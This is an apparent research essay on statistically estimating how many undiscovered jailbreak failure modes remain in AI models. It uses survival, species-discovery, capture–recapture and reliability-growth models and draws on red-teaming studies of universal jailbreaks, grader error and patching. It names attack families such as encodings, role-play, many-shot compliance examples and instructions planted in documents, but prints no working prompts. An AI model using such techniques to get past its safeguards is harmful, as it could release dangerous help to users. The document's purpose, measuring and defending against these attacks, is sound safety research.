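Medical statisticians have many alternatives to the Poisson count. In *COM–Poisson cure rate survival models*, Rodrigues, de Castro and colleagues (2009) used a distribution with an extra parameter that lets the number of causes vary more or less than a Poisson count would. They fitted it to data from 417 melanoma patients, 56% of whom were censored. Their estimate of the extra parameter was at the end of its range, where the distribution becomes geometric (the negative binomial with v = 1).

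The geometric version had a log-likelihood of −509.7, compared with −513.3 for the promotion time model and −517.6 for the mixture cure model, and all three had the same number of parameters. The data were therefore about 37 times as probable under the geometric version as under the promotion time model. The choice between these two also changes the estimated number of hidden causes. In the group with the worst outlook, the estimated cure rate of 29% corresponds to an average of 2.5 hidden causes if their number is geometric, but 1.2 if it is Poisson.

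These models correct a poor fit and give a more realistic margin of error for the zero-failure probability, but they don't explain why the count appears to vary. The melanoma result also depends on assuming that the times follow a Weibull distribution, because a Poisson count could fit any one of the curves if F were flexible enough.

Borges and colleagues acknowledge that their models are unidentifiable without covariates. They address this, as Balakrishnan and Barui do, by letting one set of patient characteristics affect the initial number of cells and a different set affect the share that survives treatment. A red-teaming study could try something similar by assuming that safety training affects the number of failure modes and that a team's experience affects only its skill. Teams and systems would have to be matched at random, because if the best team always tested the best-defended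 systems, the analyst could not separate the two effects.

### FAR.AI's comparison of random and expert search

The July 2026 study by Timm and colleagues is probably the best available evidence on how much a tester's prior knowledge helps, because it compared random and expert search using the same toolkit on the same systems. The toolkit's 67 building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 variants largely at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by judging which combinations tend to work. Both sets covered the 23 main types of attack roughly evenly.

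The targets were 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each variant on 8 requests per domain, kept it for a domain if it succeeded on at least half, and repeated this with 24 new requests. Variants that passed both rounds were then tested on all 72 requests in the domain. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

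| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants worked, so a list ten times as long would probably have produced thousands of universal jailbreaks without revealing any new weakness.

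At the observed success rates, a random search would need about 16 variants on average to find its first universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert would need one or two on either model. Expertise multiplied the success rate by 12 on Grok and by 26 on Gemini. This fits poorly with the gamma model of skill, which assumes that a team's multiplier is the same for every system. An analyst who mixed random and expert results would mistake much of the effect of expertise for a difference between models.

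Both methods succeeded most often on the same combinations of domain and model. Across the ten combinations for Grok and Gemini, the two methods' average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not uncover new kinds. That seems plausible, but the correlation is limited evidence for it, because the methods could have succeeded in the same domains by exploiting different failure modes within each. Both methods also used the same building blocks, so neither could find a weakness that required a new building block.

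### Correcting for near-duplicates

Timm and colleagues recognise that ten versions of one trick are not ten separate vulnerabilities. They measure the overlap between two variants by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number that appear in either, after leaving out any block common to every variant. They then calculate an effective number of jailbreaks:

effective number = (Σwᵢ)² / ΣΣ wᵢwⱼRᵢⱼ

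Here wᵢ is the probability that variant i passes both the quick screen and a longer test of its reliability, and Rᵢⱼ is its overlap with variant j. Suppose all the weights are equal. Fifteen jailbreaks in three families of five, with complete overlap within each family and none between families, have an effective number of 3. Ten jailbreaks in which every pair overlaps by half have an effective number of 1.8.

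The correction therefore counts something close to families, grouping attacks by their ingredients. But two attacks that share no ingredients might still exploit the same gap in a model's training, and then the effective number would be too high.

Near-duplicates raise the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak because they make successes more concentrated and easier to miss. FAR.AI calculates its headline costs by dividing total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives the $24 already mentioned for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. Correcting for near-duplicates and adding the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable raises the figure to $206.

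Where the search found no universal jailbreak, this calculation would give an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead assume that the expected number of successes from the pool was three, the largest number that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none. This gives a lower bound on the cost of about $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This bound applies only to searches with this toolkit, and only if a universal jailbreak exists.

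### Missed jailbreaks

Automated graders decided whether each response gave real help with the harmful request. To check them, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand and reviewed the disagreements. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues argue that the graders' misses don't affect the comparison between models, since the miss rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. But the misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If misses are spread evenly, a variant has to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. In biology, the graders missed 33% of true jailbreaks, so a variant that always worked would score about 67% on average and pass less than one time in ten.

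This matters for the comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5. The expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four domains were similar or higher on Grok 4.5. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. Since the same graders judged both versions, the fall in biology probably reflects a real improvement, but finding none is weak evidence that none remain. The zeros for Claude and GPT look more reliable, because reviewers found no true jailbreaks that the graders had missed in a random sample of 200 responses from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

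### Attacks that adapt to the target

The study excludes attacks that adapt to a model's responses. FAR.AI did this to control costs, and its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The expert chose variants from past experience and did not tune them to any of the four models. The comparison therefore measures the value of testers' prior knowledge and provides little evidence about what they learn during a campaign.

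Timm and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to matter most against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a comparison of 15 models, gives some support for this. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% against GPT-5.4. When attackers could respond to the models over several messages, the rates rose to 11% and 25%, more than a twofold difference between the two models. Three Amazon models, however, did better against the longer attacks. First-discovery times measured with fixed attacks may therefore rank systems differently from times measured with testers who learn as they go.

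## When is a failure the same one found twice, and what do repeats reveal?

Neither the promotion time model nor a growth model uses repeat sightings of a failure, and red-teaming produces many of them. Several testers may find the same weakness independently, or one tester may submit five rewordings of a prompt that worked. A jailbreak can also come back in a new form after a fix that blocked only the original wording.

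Repeated reports are evidence of how many failures remain undiscovered. If testers keep reporting the same ten failures, they have probably found most of what their methods can find, while if nearly every report describes something new, there is probably much more to find. An analyst has to decide which reports describe the same failure before counting repeats, and that decision can change the estimated total number of failures tenfold.

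### One set of reports, sorted two ways

Suppose a red team files 60 reports of successful jailbreaks on one model. One analyst groups them by general weakness, such as answering requests disguised in an encoding or dropping safeguards during role-play, and counts 12 failure modes. Another analyst counts each encoding and each kind of fictional scene separately and gets 45. The last two rows of the table are calculated with Chao's estimator and the Good–Turing formula, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed.

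| | Coarse sorting | Fine sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes found | 12 | 45 |
| Failure modes with exactly one report | 3 | 36 |
| Failure modes with exactly two reports | 3 | 6 |
| Estimated total, including undiscovered | 13.5 | 153 |
| Estimated chance that the next report is of a new failure mode | 5% | 60% |

Testing looks almost finished under the coarse sorting, but more than 100 failure modes remain undiscovered under the fine sorting. Both analysts can be right, because the next report has about a 55% chance of being a new variant of a weakness already on the coarse list.

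The total that matters depends on how the developer fixes failures. If one round of training deals with every encoding, the coarse total is the useful one, but if each patch blocks a single encoding, the developer faces closer to 153 separate repairs. Li, Hays and colleagues tie the sorting to repairs by counting a failure as new if existing fixes would not have dealt with it. This rule has the odd effect that careless patches lead to a higher count of failure modes than thorough ones.

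Sorting has the same effect on another kind of real data. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose short instructions that might improve a prompt, 180 for each of five benchmarks. When they merged only instructions that shared at least half of their combined words, nearly every instruction was its own species, and the estimated chance that the next one would be new stayed near 100%. When they required only a quarter, the same data gave finite estimates of the total number of species, from about 191 on one benchmark to about 550 on another.

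Matching by words also treats paraphrases as different, which would be a serious weakness with jailbreaks because attackers reword prompts to get past filters. FAR.AI's correction for near-duplicates avoids this by comparing the components of attacks instead of their wording.

The estimated total also depends on the searcher. For one benchmark, Spangher and colleagues estimated 337 instructions when a small model proposed them and 1,061 when a more advanced model did. Leaving out each of the small model's three runs in turn gave estimates from 159 to 498.

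Changing what counts can even reverse a comparison between two models. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked language models to name mathematical theorems and estimated how many each model could eventually name. When they counted only results called theorems, the estimate was higher for Qwen2.5-7B than for ChatGPT-3.5, at 1,162 to 1,064. When they also counted lemmas, laws, formulas and the like, it was lower, at 1,385 to 1,703. They treated two names as the same theorem if both led to the same reference page. A red team would need a comparable catalogue of failures, preferably written before testing starts so that nobody can adjust the sorting to get a reassuring total.

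### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two red teams that test the same system separately can do the same with their lists of failure modes. If the teams find a and b failure modes, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

Suppose team A finds 20 failure modes, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's list, so it presumably found about half of all failure modes, which puts the estimated total at 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves an estimated 5 undiscovered. If a stricter analyst accepts only 2 of the 10 matches, the estimated total rises to 150.

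The method assumes that the pool of failure modes stays the same, that the analyst matches the lists correctly, and that failure modes found by one team are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. Red teams will usually violate the last assumption, because they read the same papers and try the same published techniques.

Suppose a system has 100 failure modes, of which 20 can be found with published techniques and 80 need original work. Each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, so each has a list of 20. On average the lists share 13, nearly all of them easy, and the formula gives a total of about 31. The teams have found 27 between them, so the estimate implies that about 4 remain, when 73 actually do. Using the same methods is enough to cause this underestimate, even if the teams never communicate.

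Estimating easy and hard failures separately would solve this in principle. But with these numbers, the two teams would find any of the same hard failures in fewer than one study in five, and without any overlap the formula gives no finite estimate. Choosing teams that work differently would probably help more, although teams that divide the work between them overlap too little, which makes the estimated total too large.

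*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) notes that researchers who use the same techniques can have a high overlap in the software vulnerabilities they find, even deeply buried ones. Published finds also attract people to the same places. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the example of two well-known researchers whose run of discoveries in Microsoft's malware scanner suggested to others that it was worth searching. The paper suggests timing as a clue, since finds months apart are more likely to be independent than finds in quick succession.

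### Good–Turing and Chao

With a single pool of reports, an analyst can use the number of reports for each failure mode. A singleton is a failure mode with exactly one report. I. J. Good published the basic formula in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next report is of a new kind, as

missing mass = f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of singletons and n is the number of reports. To see why, take one of the 60 reports out of the pile and ask whether any of the other 59 describes the same failure mode. With the coarse sorting, the answer is no for 3 of the 60 reports. A report was therefore new relative to the rest 5% of the time, and the next report should be new about as often.

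The formula assumes that the reports are independent draws from one unchanging source, but it assumes nothing about how many failure modes exist or how common each one is. If one tester breaks independence by sending in 30 more rewordings of a known jailbreak, n rises from 60 to 90 and the estimate falls from 5% to 3.3%, even though the rewordings add no information about undiscovered failure modes. An analyst can reduce this problem by counting each failure mode at most once per tester.

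Chao's estimator, from 1984, gives a minimum for the number of undiscovered failure modes. Suppose testers report failure mode i an average of μᵢ times, and the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution. The expected numbers of failure modes with no reports, one report and two reports are then

- f₀ = Σ exp(−μᵢ)
- f₁ = Σ μᵢ exp(−μᵢ)
- f₂ = Σ μᵢ² exp(−μᵢ) / 2

A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, says that f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂. Rearranging gives

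f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

With the coarse sorting this is 9/6, or 1.5, and with the fine sorting it is 1,296/12, or 108. The two sides are equal only if all failure modes are equally easy to find. Otherwise the true number is higher, with no upper limit, because failures that are rare enough leave no trace in the data. A common correction for small samples, which also works when f₂ is zero, lowers the total from 13.5 to 12.75 with the coarse sorting and from 153 to 135 with the fine sorting.

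Chao's minimum can be far below the true number of unseen categories, as an example with language models shows. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, took 15 answers that a model gave to one question and sorted them into six meanings. Three meanings came up once and two came up twice. To test the estimates against a known truth, the researchers assumed that another 21 meanings existed, each with a 1% chance of appearing. Good–Turing gives a missing mass of 20%, close to the assumed 21%, but Chao's formula gives 2.25 unseen meanings instead of 21.

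Small samples make both estimates unstable. If a sixteenth answer had repeated one of the three singletons, the Good–Turing estimate would have dropped from 20% to 12.5% and Chao's from 2.25 to 0.67. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass towards 50%, and moves it further when singletons make up more of the sample. In this example, it raises the original estimate only from 20% to 20.4%.

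### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods into software testing. It applies them to fuzzers, programs that search for bugs by generating huge numbers of inputs. Each input corresponds to an animal that an ecologist catches, and what the input makes the program do, such as crashing at a particular line, corresponds to the animal's species. Engineers can then use ecologists' methods to estimate how many species exist, how likely the next input is to reveal a new one, and how many new ones a given amount of extra testing would reveal.

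The central hypothesis is that the rare species already found are informative about those not yet found, so the estimates rely mostly on singletons and doubletons, the species seen exactly once or twice. Böhme tested this by running a popular fuzzer, AFL, on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. AFL violates the assumption of independent draws because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that produced interesting behavior. The estimates still had fairly low bias, and they became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

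This is encouraging for automated red-teaming, where attackers also build on what has worked. Human red teams have a harder problem, because they produce only hundreds or thousands of reports, while a fuzzer produces millions of inputs. A jailbreak may also exploit several weaknesses at once, for example by combining role-play with an encoding. Böhme includes a version of the framework for inputs that belong to more than one species, but the experiments tested only the version with one species per input.

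A fuzzer's discovery probability applies to the next input from that fuzzer. Likewise, an estimate from red-team reports applies to the next report from similar testers using similar methods. The estimate is useful for deciding whether to keep the team working, but it does not measure the risk to users.

### A bound on what users will meet

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas use the Good–Turing formula to argue that if each report is a real encounter by an ordinary user, the share of reports that are singletons is an upper bound on the probability that a user meets a defect that testing missed. They suppose that every singleton comes from an infinite pool of rare defects, none of which would ever come up twice. Some singletons are ordinary defects that happened to come up once, so the share tends to overestimate that probability.

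The leave-one-out argument for Good–Turing leads to the same conclusion. On average, f₁/n equals the chance that the next report shows a new failure after n − 1 reports, which is slightly higher than the chance after n. But the bound holds only on average, and the paper's simulations with 20 equally common defects show how often it fails in single samples.

| Reports | Average share of singletons | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the share was at least the true value |
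|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 50 reports, the supposed upper bound was below the true value in 43% of samples. With 100 reports, it held in 89% of samples, but almost entirely because testing had found all 20 defects in about that many. The true value in those samples was zero, so no estimate could fall below it. When a defect was missing, the true value was at least 5%, and the share of singletons almost never reached that. A developer who wants a guarantee for one particular system has to add a margin for sampling error, and the paper cites published inequalities that provide one.

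Some defects are hidden behind others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a defect to a closed door, because users cannot reach the code behind it until someone fixes it. Users must reach the blocking defect before they can meet the defects behind it, so the hidden defects together cannot affect more users than the blocking defect does. If the blocking defect is undiscovered, a bound on the probability of meeting it also bounds the probability of meeting any defect behind it, however many there are.

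This argument does not cover failures hidden behind a known failure that the developer is about to fix. Suppose an AI agent fails to log in for 30% of users. Testers report this many times, so it is not a singleton and adds nothing to the bound. After the fix, those users go on to the next step, where the agent might delete their files, and no earlier report could have revealed that. The paper describes the estimate as a snapshot of the software in its current state, so the developer would need fresh encounters after each important fix.

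The bound also needs data on how many users encountered each defect. Public bug archives usually contain one entry per defect regardless of that number, so almost every defect looks like a singleton. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatic crash records that include these counts. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent would be a random sample of ordinary conversations, with the failures in them identified and sorted. Red-team reports can't replace this sample, because a jailbreak that every expert tries would appear constantly in the reports but hardly ever in ordinary use.

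A developer should also count the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Every draw in the paper's simulations is an encounter with a defect, so the share of draws that are singletons estimates the chance that the next failure is new. If 60 failures came from 10,000 conversations and 3 were singletons, about 5% of further failures would be new, but only about 3 in 10,000 further conversations would contain a new failure.

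### How often do people find the same software vulnerability?

Researchers have measured repeats directly in software security. Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many had reports from at least two separate parties.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
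| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The true rates are probably higher. Once a developer publishes a fix, people have little reason to report the vulnerability again, so the count effectively stops. Records also omit some repeats. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one in its records.

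Duplicate labels can also overstate how often different parties find the same bug. The first version of the study relied on the labels in Chrome's bug database, but many of those duplicates came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting the same bug twice. The rediscovery rate fell when the researchers checked the records by hand and counted only duplicates reported by two different parties.

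About 20% of the rediscovered Chrome vulnerabilities had more than two reports, so roughly 1,600 vulnerabilities had one report and 156 had two. From these counts, Chao's formula would give a minimum of about 10,000 vulnerabilities. That estimate would be too high because many of the vulnerabilities with one report were fixed before anyone else could report them. A developer who patches jailbreaks quickly would get an inflated estimate for the same reason.

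Rediscovery rates also vary with severity. In figures that the bug bounty company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues, the rate was 16.9% for the most severe vulnerabilities, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels. A high rate of repeats among moderate failures is therefore a poor guide to how many severe ones remain.

Ablon and Bogart, at the RAND Corporation, found much lower rates. They studied 207 exploits, which are working programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, from a private research group's collection covering 2002 to 2016. Other people discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the vulnerabilities behind these exploits in a typical year, and 0.87% in a typical 90-day period. Herr and colleagues found three-month rates of 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

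Herr and colleagues counted cases in which any two parties reported the same flaw to a developer, while the RAND study measured how often public discoveries matched a private collection of vulnerabilities that specialists had chosen for use in attacks. Vulnerabilities chosen this way are probably harder to find. The RAND study also could not detect outsiders who found the same vulnerability and kept quiet. About 60% of its vulnerabilities affected closed-source software, while Herr and colleagues used only open-source projects.

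Some of the gap also comes from how RAND summarised its data. The 5.76% is a median across years, and the 0.87% is a median across 90-day periods. For 30-day periods the median was zero, even though other people found some of the vulnerabilities. A survival analysis of 127 exploits in the same report assumes a constant hazard and estimates an average life of 6.9 years before public discovery. This implies that 1 − exp(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%, become public in their first year. That is close to the 12.7% in the other study, although the match may be partly luck. The survival analysis excluded exploits whose status was unknown, which probably raised its rate.

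Both studies date from 2017, before AI tools made it much easier to search for vulnerabilities. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes a surge of low-quality reports, many generated by AI, and notes that Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334% over three weeks. It does not give a new rediscovery rate, but cites evidence that valid duplicates rose disproportionately when more people joined bug bounty programmes during the COVID-19 pandemic. Programmes usually pay only for the first valid report, so researchers have little reason to submit a repeat if they know about the earlier one.

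AI tools could raise the duplicate rate further if many researchers rely on the same few models, since those models may tend to find the same flaws. More duplicates would then be weak evidence that few vulnerabilities remain.

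## Does the set of failures stay fixed while people test?

The methods described so far all assume that the set of failure modes stays fixed during testing, except perhaps when someone removes a failure that testers have found. But developers often patch a deployed AI system, retrain it or connect it to new tools while testers are still working.

### Patches, retraining and new abilities

A patch can remove failure modes that nobody has found yet. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), researchers trained a small safety add-on for a language model. Across three attack methods, jailbreaks succeeded on all 100 sampled behaviours without the add-on and on none with it. The original model was unaligned, so this is weak evidence about how patches affect a well-defended model. But Gleave reports that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

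Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how much effort is saved by patches that block a whole family of attacks when a tester picks attacks at random. For 15 attacks in three families of five, their formula gives an average of 50 picks to fix everything if each patch blocks one attack, but only 5.5 if each patch blocks a family. With family-wide patches, the list of discovered failures understates how many failure modes the system originally had, because the patches remove most of them before testers find them.

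Other patches block the reported wording but not paraphrases of it. *PatchBench* (2026) is a test set for this problem, built from 400 jailbreaks that researchers confirmed by hand on the model to be repaired. It checks whether a patch also blocks reworded, reformatted or translated versions of the same request, and whether the model still answers harmless prompts that look similar.

Retraining can create failures as well as remove them. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests. One attack tries many versions of a prompt, using the model's replies to guide the search, and the other makes a single attempt at persuasion.

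| Model | Search succeeded | Persuasion succeeded | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 8.2% |

The newest model did worst, and the weak points differed between models. Opus 4.8 could be persuaded on requests about ransomware and software exploits, which both Fable models almost always resisted, while persuasion worked on 46% of the requests about psychological manipulation put to Fable 5.1. The comparison is flawed because a newer AI model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1 and may have been more persuasive. Success rates also don't measure how many failure modes a model has.

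Resistance to jailbreaks has generally improved. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates mostly fell in newer models. This result, like the fall in 0DIN's jailbreak counts for Claude, is better evidence about known failures than about unknown ones.

New abilities add failure modes that earlier testing could not have found. When developers let models read much longer prompts, attackers began filling prompts with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, which makes the model reading them more likely to comply. An assistant that reads documents can encounter instructions that an attacker planted in them. N is therefore the number of failure modes in a particular version with particular tools, and a count made before an upgrade may not apply after it.

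### Imperfect debugging

Software engineers call repairs that go wrong "imperfect debugging". *A testing-coverage software reliability model considering fault removal efficiency and error generation* (Li and Pham, 2017) distinguishes repairs that leave the original fault in place from repairs that introduce a new one. Only the second kind increases the total number of faults, and reliability growth models account for it by replacing the fixed total with a function of time, a(t).

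In a simple version described by Samal, Kushwaha and Kumar (2023), in *A Testing-Effort Based SRGM Incorporating Imperfect Debugging and Change Point*, each find leads to β new faults on average. If the program starts with a faults and testers find each at rate b, the expected number found by time t is

m(t) = a/(1 − β) × (1 − exp(−(1 − β)bt))

This is the Goel–Okumoto curve with different labels. The discovery times can determine a/(1 − β) and (1 − β)b, but not β itself. For the earlier example of ten discoveries in 100 hours, these three descriptions fit equally well:

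| New failure modes per find (β) | Present at the start | Introduced by hour 100 | Still hidden at hour 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 9.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 5 | 0.7 |

All three forecast 1.3 further finds, even though the original pool could be half the size, because future repairs will add more failure modes when β is above zero. An analyst has to get β from another source. Samal and colleagues simply set it to 0.2 for the first part of their data and 0.5 for the rest.

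A more flexible model can estimate an introduction rate, but only by assuming how that rate changes. *Hyper-Geometric Distribution Software Reliability Growth Model with Imperfect Debugging* (Hou, Kuo and Chang, 1995) fitted two models to 460 faults found in a switching system. The two-parameter model, which assumes a fixed pool, estimated 546 original faults, leaving 86 undiscovered. The four-parameter model, which assumes that the introduction rate falls as programmers gain experience, estimated 367 original faults and fit the data somewhat better.

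They put the number of introduced faults at 93 (460 minus 367). That is too low unless testers had found every fault. Their fitted parameters imply roughly 145 introduced faults, with 50 still hidden.

Extra parameters can make the estimate of undiscovered faults much less certain. Li and Pham compared 12 models on a database program in which testers found 328 faults over 19 weeks. They scored each model by AIC, a measure of fit that adds two points for every parameter. Lower scores are better. A three-parameter model with a fixed pool of faults scored 205.0 and implies that 27 faults were undiscovered. Their own seven-parameter model scored 203.3, and they estimated that 464 were undiscovered. The difference of 1.7 points is too small to settle which model is right.

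The figure of 464 is arbitrary, because different parameter values can give the same curve. Their model includes the original number of faults, a, the share of repairs that work, r, the rate at which new faults are introduced, β, and a detection factor, q. The curve depends on these only through a/(r − β) and q(r − β). The published estimates are a = 628, r = 0.6 and β = 0.5. The curve would be exactly the same if repairs were perfect, there were no new faults, q were a tenth as large and the original number of faults were about 6,280. Nearly 6,000 faults would then be undiscovered.

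Li and Pham also tried adding a growth parameter to Goel–Okumoto. Its best estimate was effectively zero in all three of their data sets, so it added a two-point penalty without improving the fit. Repairs may still have introduced faults, because faults introduced in proportion to the number found would not change the shape of the curve.

New failures may also arrive at a steady rate, whatever testers find. Yamada's *Software Reliability Modeling Research and Its Brief History in My Career* describes a model in which the original faults run out but faults introduced later keep causing failures at a constant rate. The model assumes that nobody can tell which kind of fault caused a given failure.

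Suppose a system starts with five failure modes, each with an average discovery time of 20 hours, and updates add others that testers find at a rate of five per 100 hours. Testers can expect to find about ten failure modes in the first 100 hours. A Goel–Okumoto model fitted to the expected discovery curve estimates that the system started with 11.6, more than twice the true number, because the later discoveries look like original failure modes that were harder to find. The model also forecasts only 1.7 more discoveries, however long testing continues, but testers can expect about 45 in the next 900 hours.

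AI developers who keep old versions can run each new jailbreak on the version from before the update. If a jailbreak works there too, the failure mode is probably older than the update.

### Models withdrawn before anyone breaks them

Many models will be retired before testers find a failure. An analyst can treat such a model as censored if the models withdrawn at any point are as vulnerable, on average, as those of the same type that remain. This assumption is reasonable when the developer fixed the retirement date in advance. The analyst is then estimating what testers would have found if the model had stayed available.

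Others may want to know how many models will actually be broken while in service. Withdrawal is then a competing event, like the deaths in Putter and Andersen's leukaemia data, because it prevents the discovery. Suppose testers break models at a constant rate of one per 1,000 hours of testing, and developers withdraw them at one per 500 hours. Without withdrawals, testers would break 63% of the models within 1,000 hours. With withdrawals, they break only 32%. Both figures are correct, but the second is lower only because developers withdraw many models before testers break them, so quoting it as a measure of robustness would be misleading.

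Neither treatment works well when a weakness causes the withdrawal. According to Gleave, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to cybersecurity. An analyst who counts only universal jailbreaks would have to censor the model at that point, even though its own weakness ended the observation.

A replacement model may inherit failure modes that testers did not find in the old one. These are probably harder to find than average, and an analyst who restarts the clock at zero would ignore this.

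### Failures that a method cannot find

Discoveries can also stop because the testers' methods have reached their limit. Gokhale, Philip and colleagues (1996), in *Unification of finite failure non-homogeneous Poisson process models through test coverage*, built this possibility into the growth model:

m(t) = θ × K × c(t)

c(t) is the share of possible fault locations that testers have reached by time t, and K is the probability that they recognise a fault when they reach it. Coverage is defective if c(t) levels off below 1. Discoveries level off at pθ, where p is K times the final value of c(t).

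Suppose a system has 20 failure modes on average, the testers' methods can reach 60% of them, and automated graders recognise 76% of those, about the same share as FAR.AI's graders recognised. Then p is 0.46, and discoveries stop at about nine with eleven still hidden. A system with only nine failure modes and perfect testing would produce the same curve. (Repeated attempts would give the graders more chances, so the true K might be higher.)

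The promotion time model has the same problem, because its survival function becomes exp(−pθF(t)). With θ = 3 and p = 0.46, the curve levels off at 25%, although only 5% of systems have no failure modes.

In Franco's study, fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, produced 17 confirmed jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 in 46,956 attempts, while the search attack succeeded on 393 of 7,826 requests. A team that used only fixed disguises would have seen discoveries almost stop and might have concluded that the model had few failures left. Switching to a very different method therefore tests a plateau better than spending more hours on the old one.

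Engineers testing conventional software can measure coverage, such as by recording which lines of code a test runs. Gokhale and colleagues cite evidence that testing without such measurements may leave as much as 45% of the code unexercised. If faults are spread evenly, as their model assumes, a team that found 11 faults while exercising only 55% of the code would have missed nine. A language model has no comparable list of places to check. Red teams can count the topics they have tried, but a model that refuses a hundred phrasings of a request on one topic may comply with the next.

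The 1996 paper is also weak evidence that analysts can estimate defective coverage from failure times, because the three types of coverage curve it fits to four data sets all eventually rise to 1. The defective version is useful mainly as a warning, unless testers can measure p separately, for example by planting known failures and seeing how many they find.

### Finds that nobody reports

A developer's records also leave out discoveries that people keep to themselves. If people report a share s of their discoveries, the expected number of reports is sθF(t), and s is as hard to separate from θ as p is.

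In August 2026, Gleave described why s may be low. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, both required researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Gleave's co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

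Reports that do arrive may still not appear in the data. Developers grade severity by their own rubrics, which are mostly unpublished, and they have an incentive to grade low. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. Outside analysts therefore see only part of what the developer sees.

The share can also change suddenly. Anthropic recently opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that anyone can join without a non-disclosure agreement. If a programme like this raised s from 20% to 60%, reports would triple even if the model and the testers' success stayed the same. When a new channel opens, an analyst should treat it as a break in the data.

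Failures that someone has found but not reported are more dangerous than undiscovered ones, because that person already knows how to use them. A growth model fitted to reports counts both as hidden.

### Defence when the attack surface keeps growing

Majumdar and Chavan published a formal model in October 2026 of when repeated finding and fixing is enough. In each round, testers find some of the attacks that still work, and the developer repairs them. Majumdar and Chavan assume that every repair works, that later updates preserve it, and that each attack that still works has at least a minimum chance, ε, of being found in each round.

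If the number of possible attacks is a finite N, the developer eventually fixes them all. The probability that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t, where ε is the minimum chance that a round finds a given remaining attack. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, 991 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none remain. Ten times as many attacks would add about 230 rounds, but halving ε would add nearly 1,000. The number of rounds needed therefore depends more on how hard the best-hidden attack is to find than on how many attacks there are.

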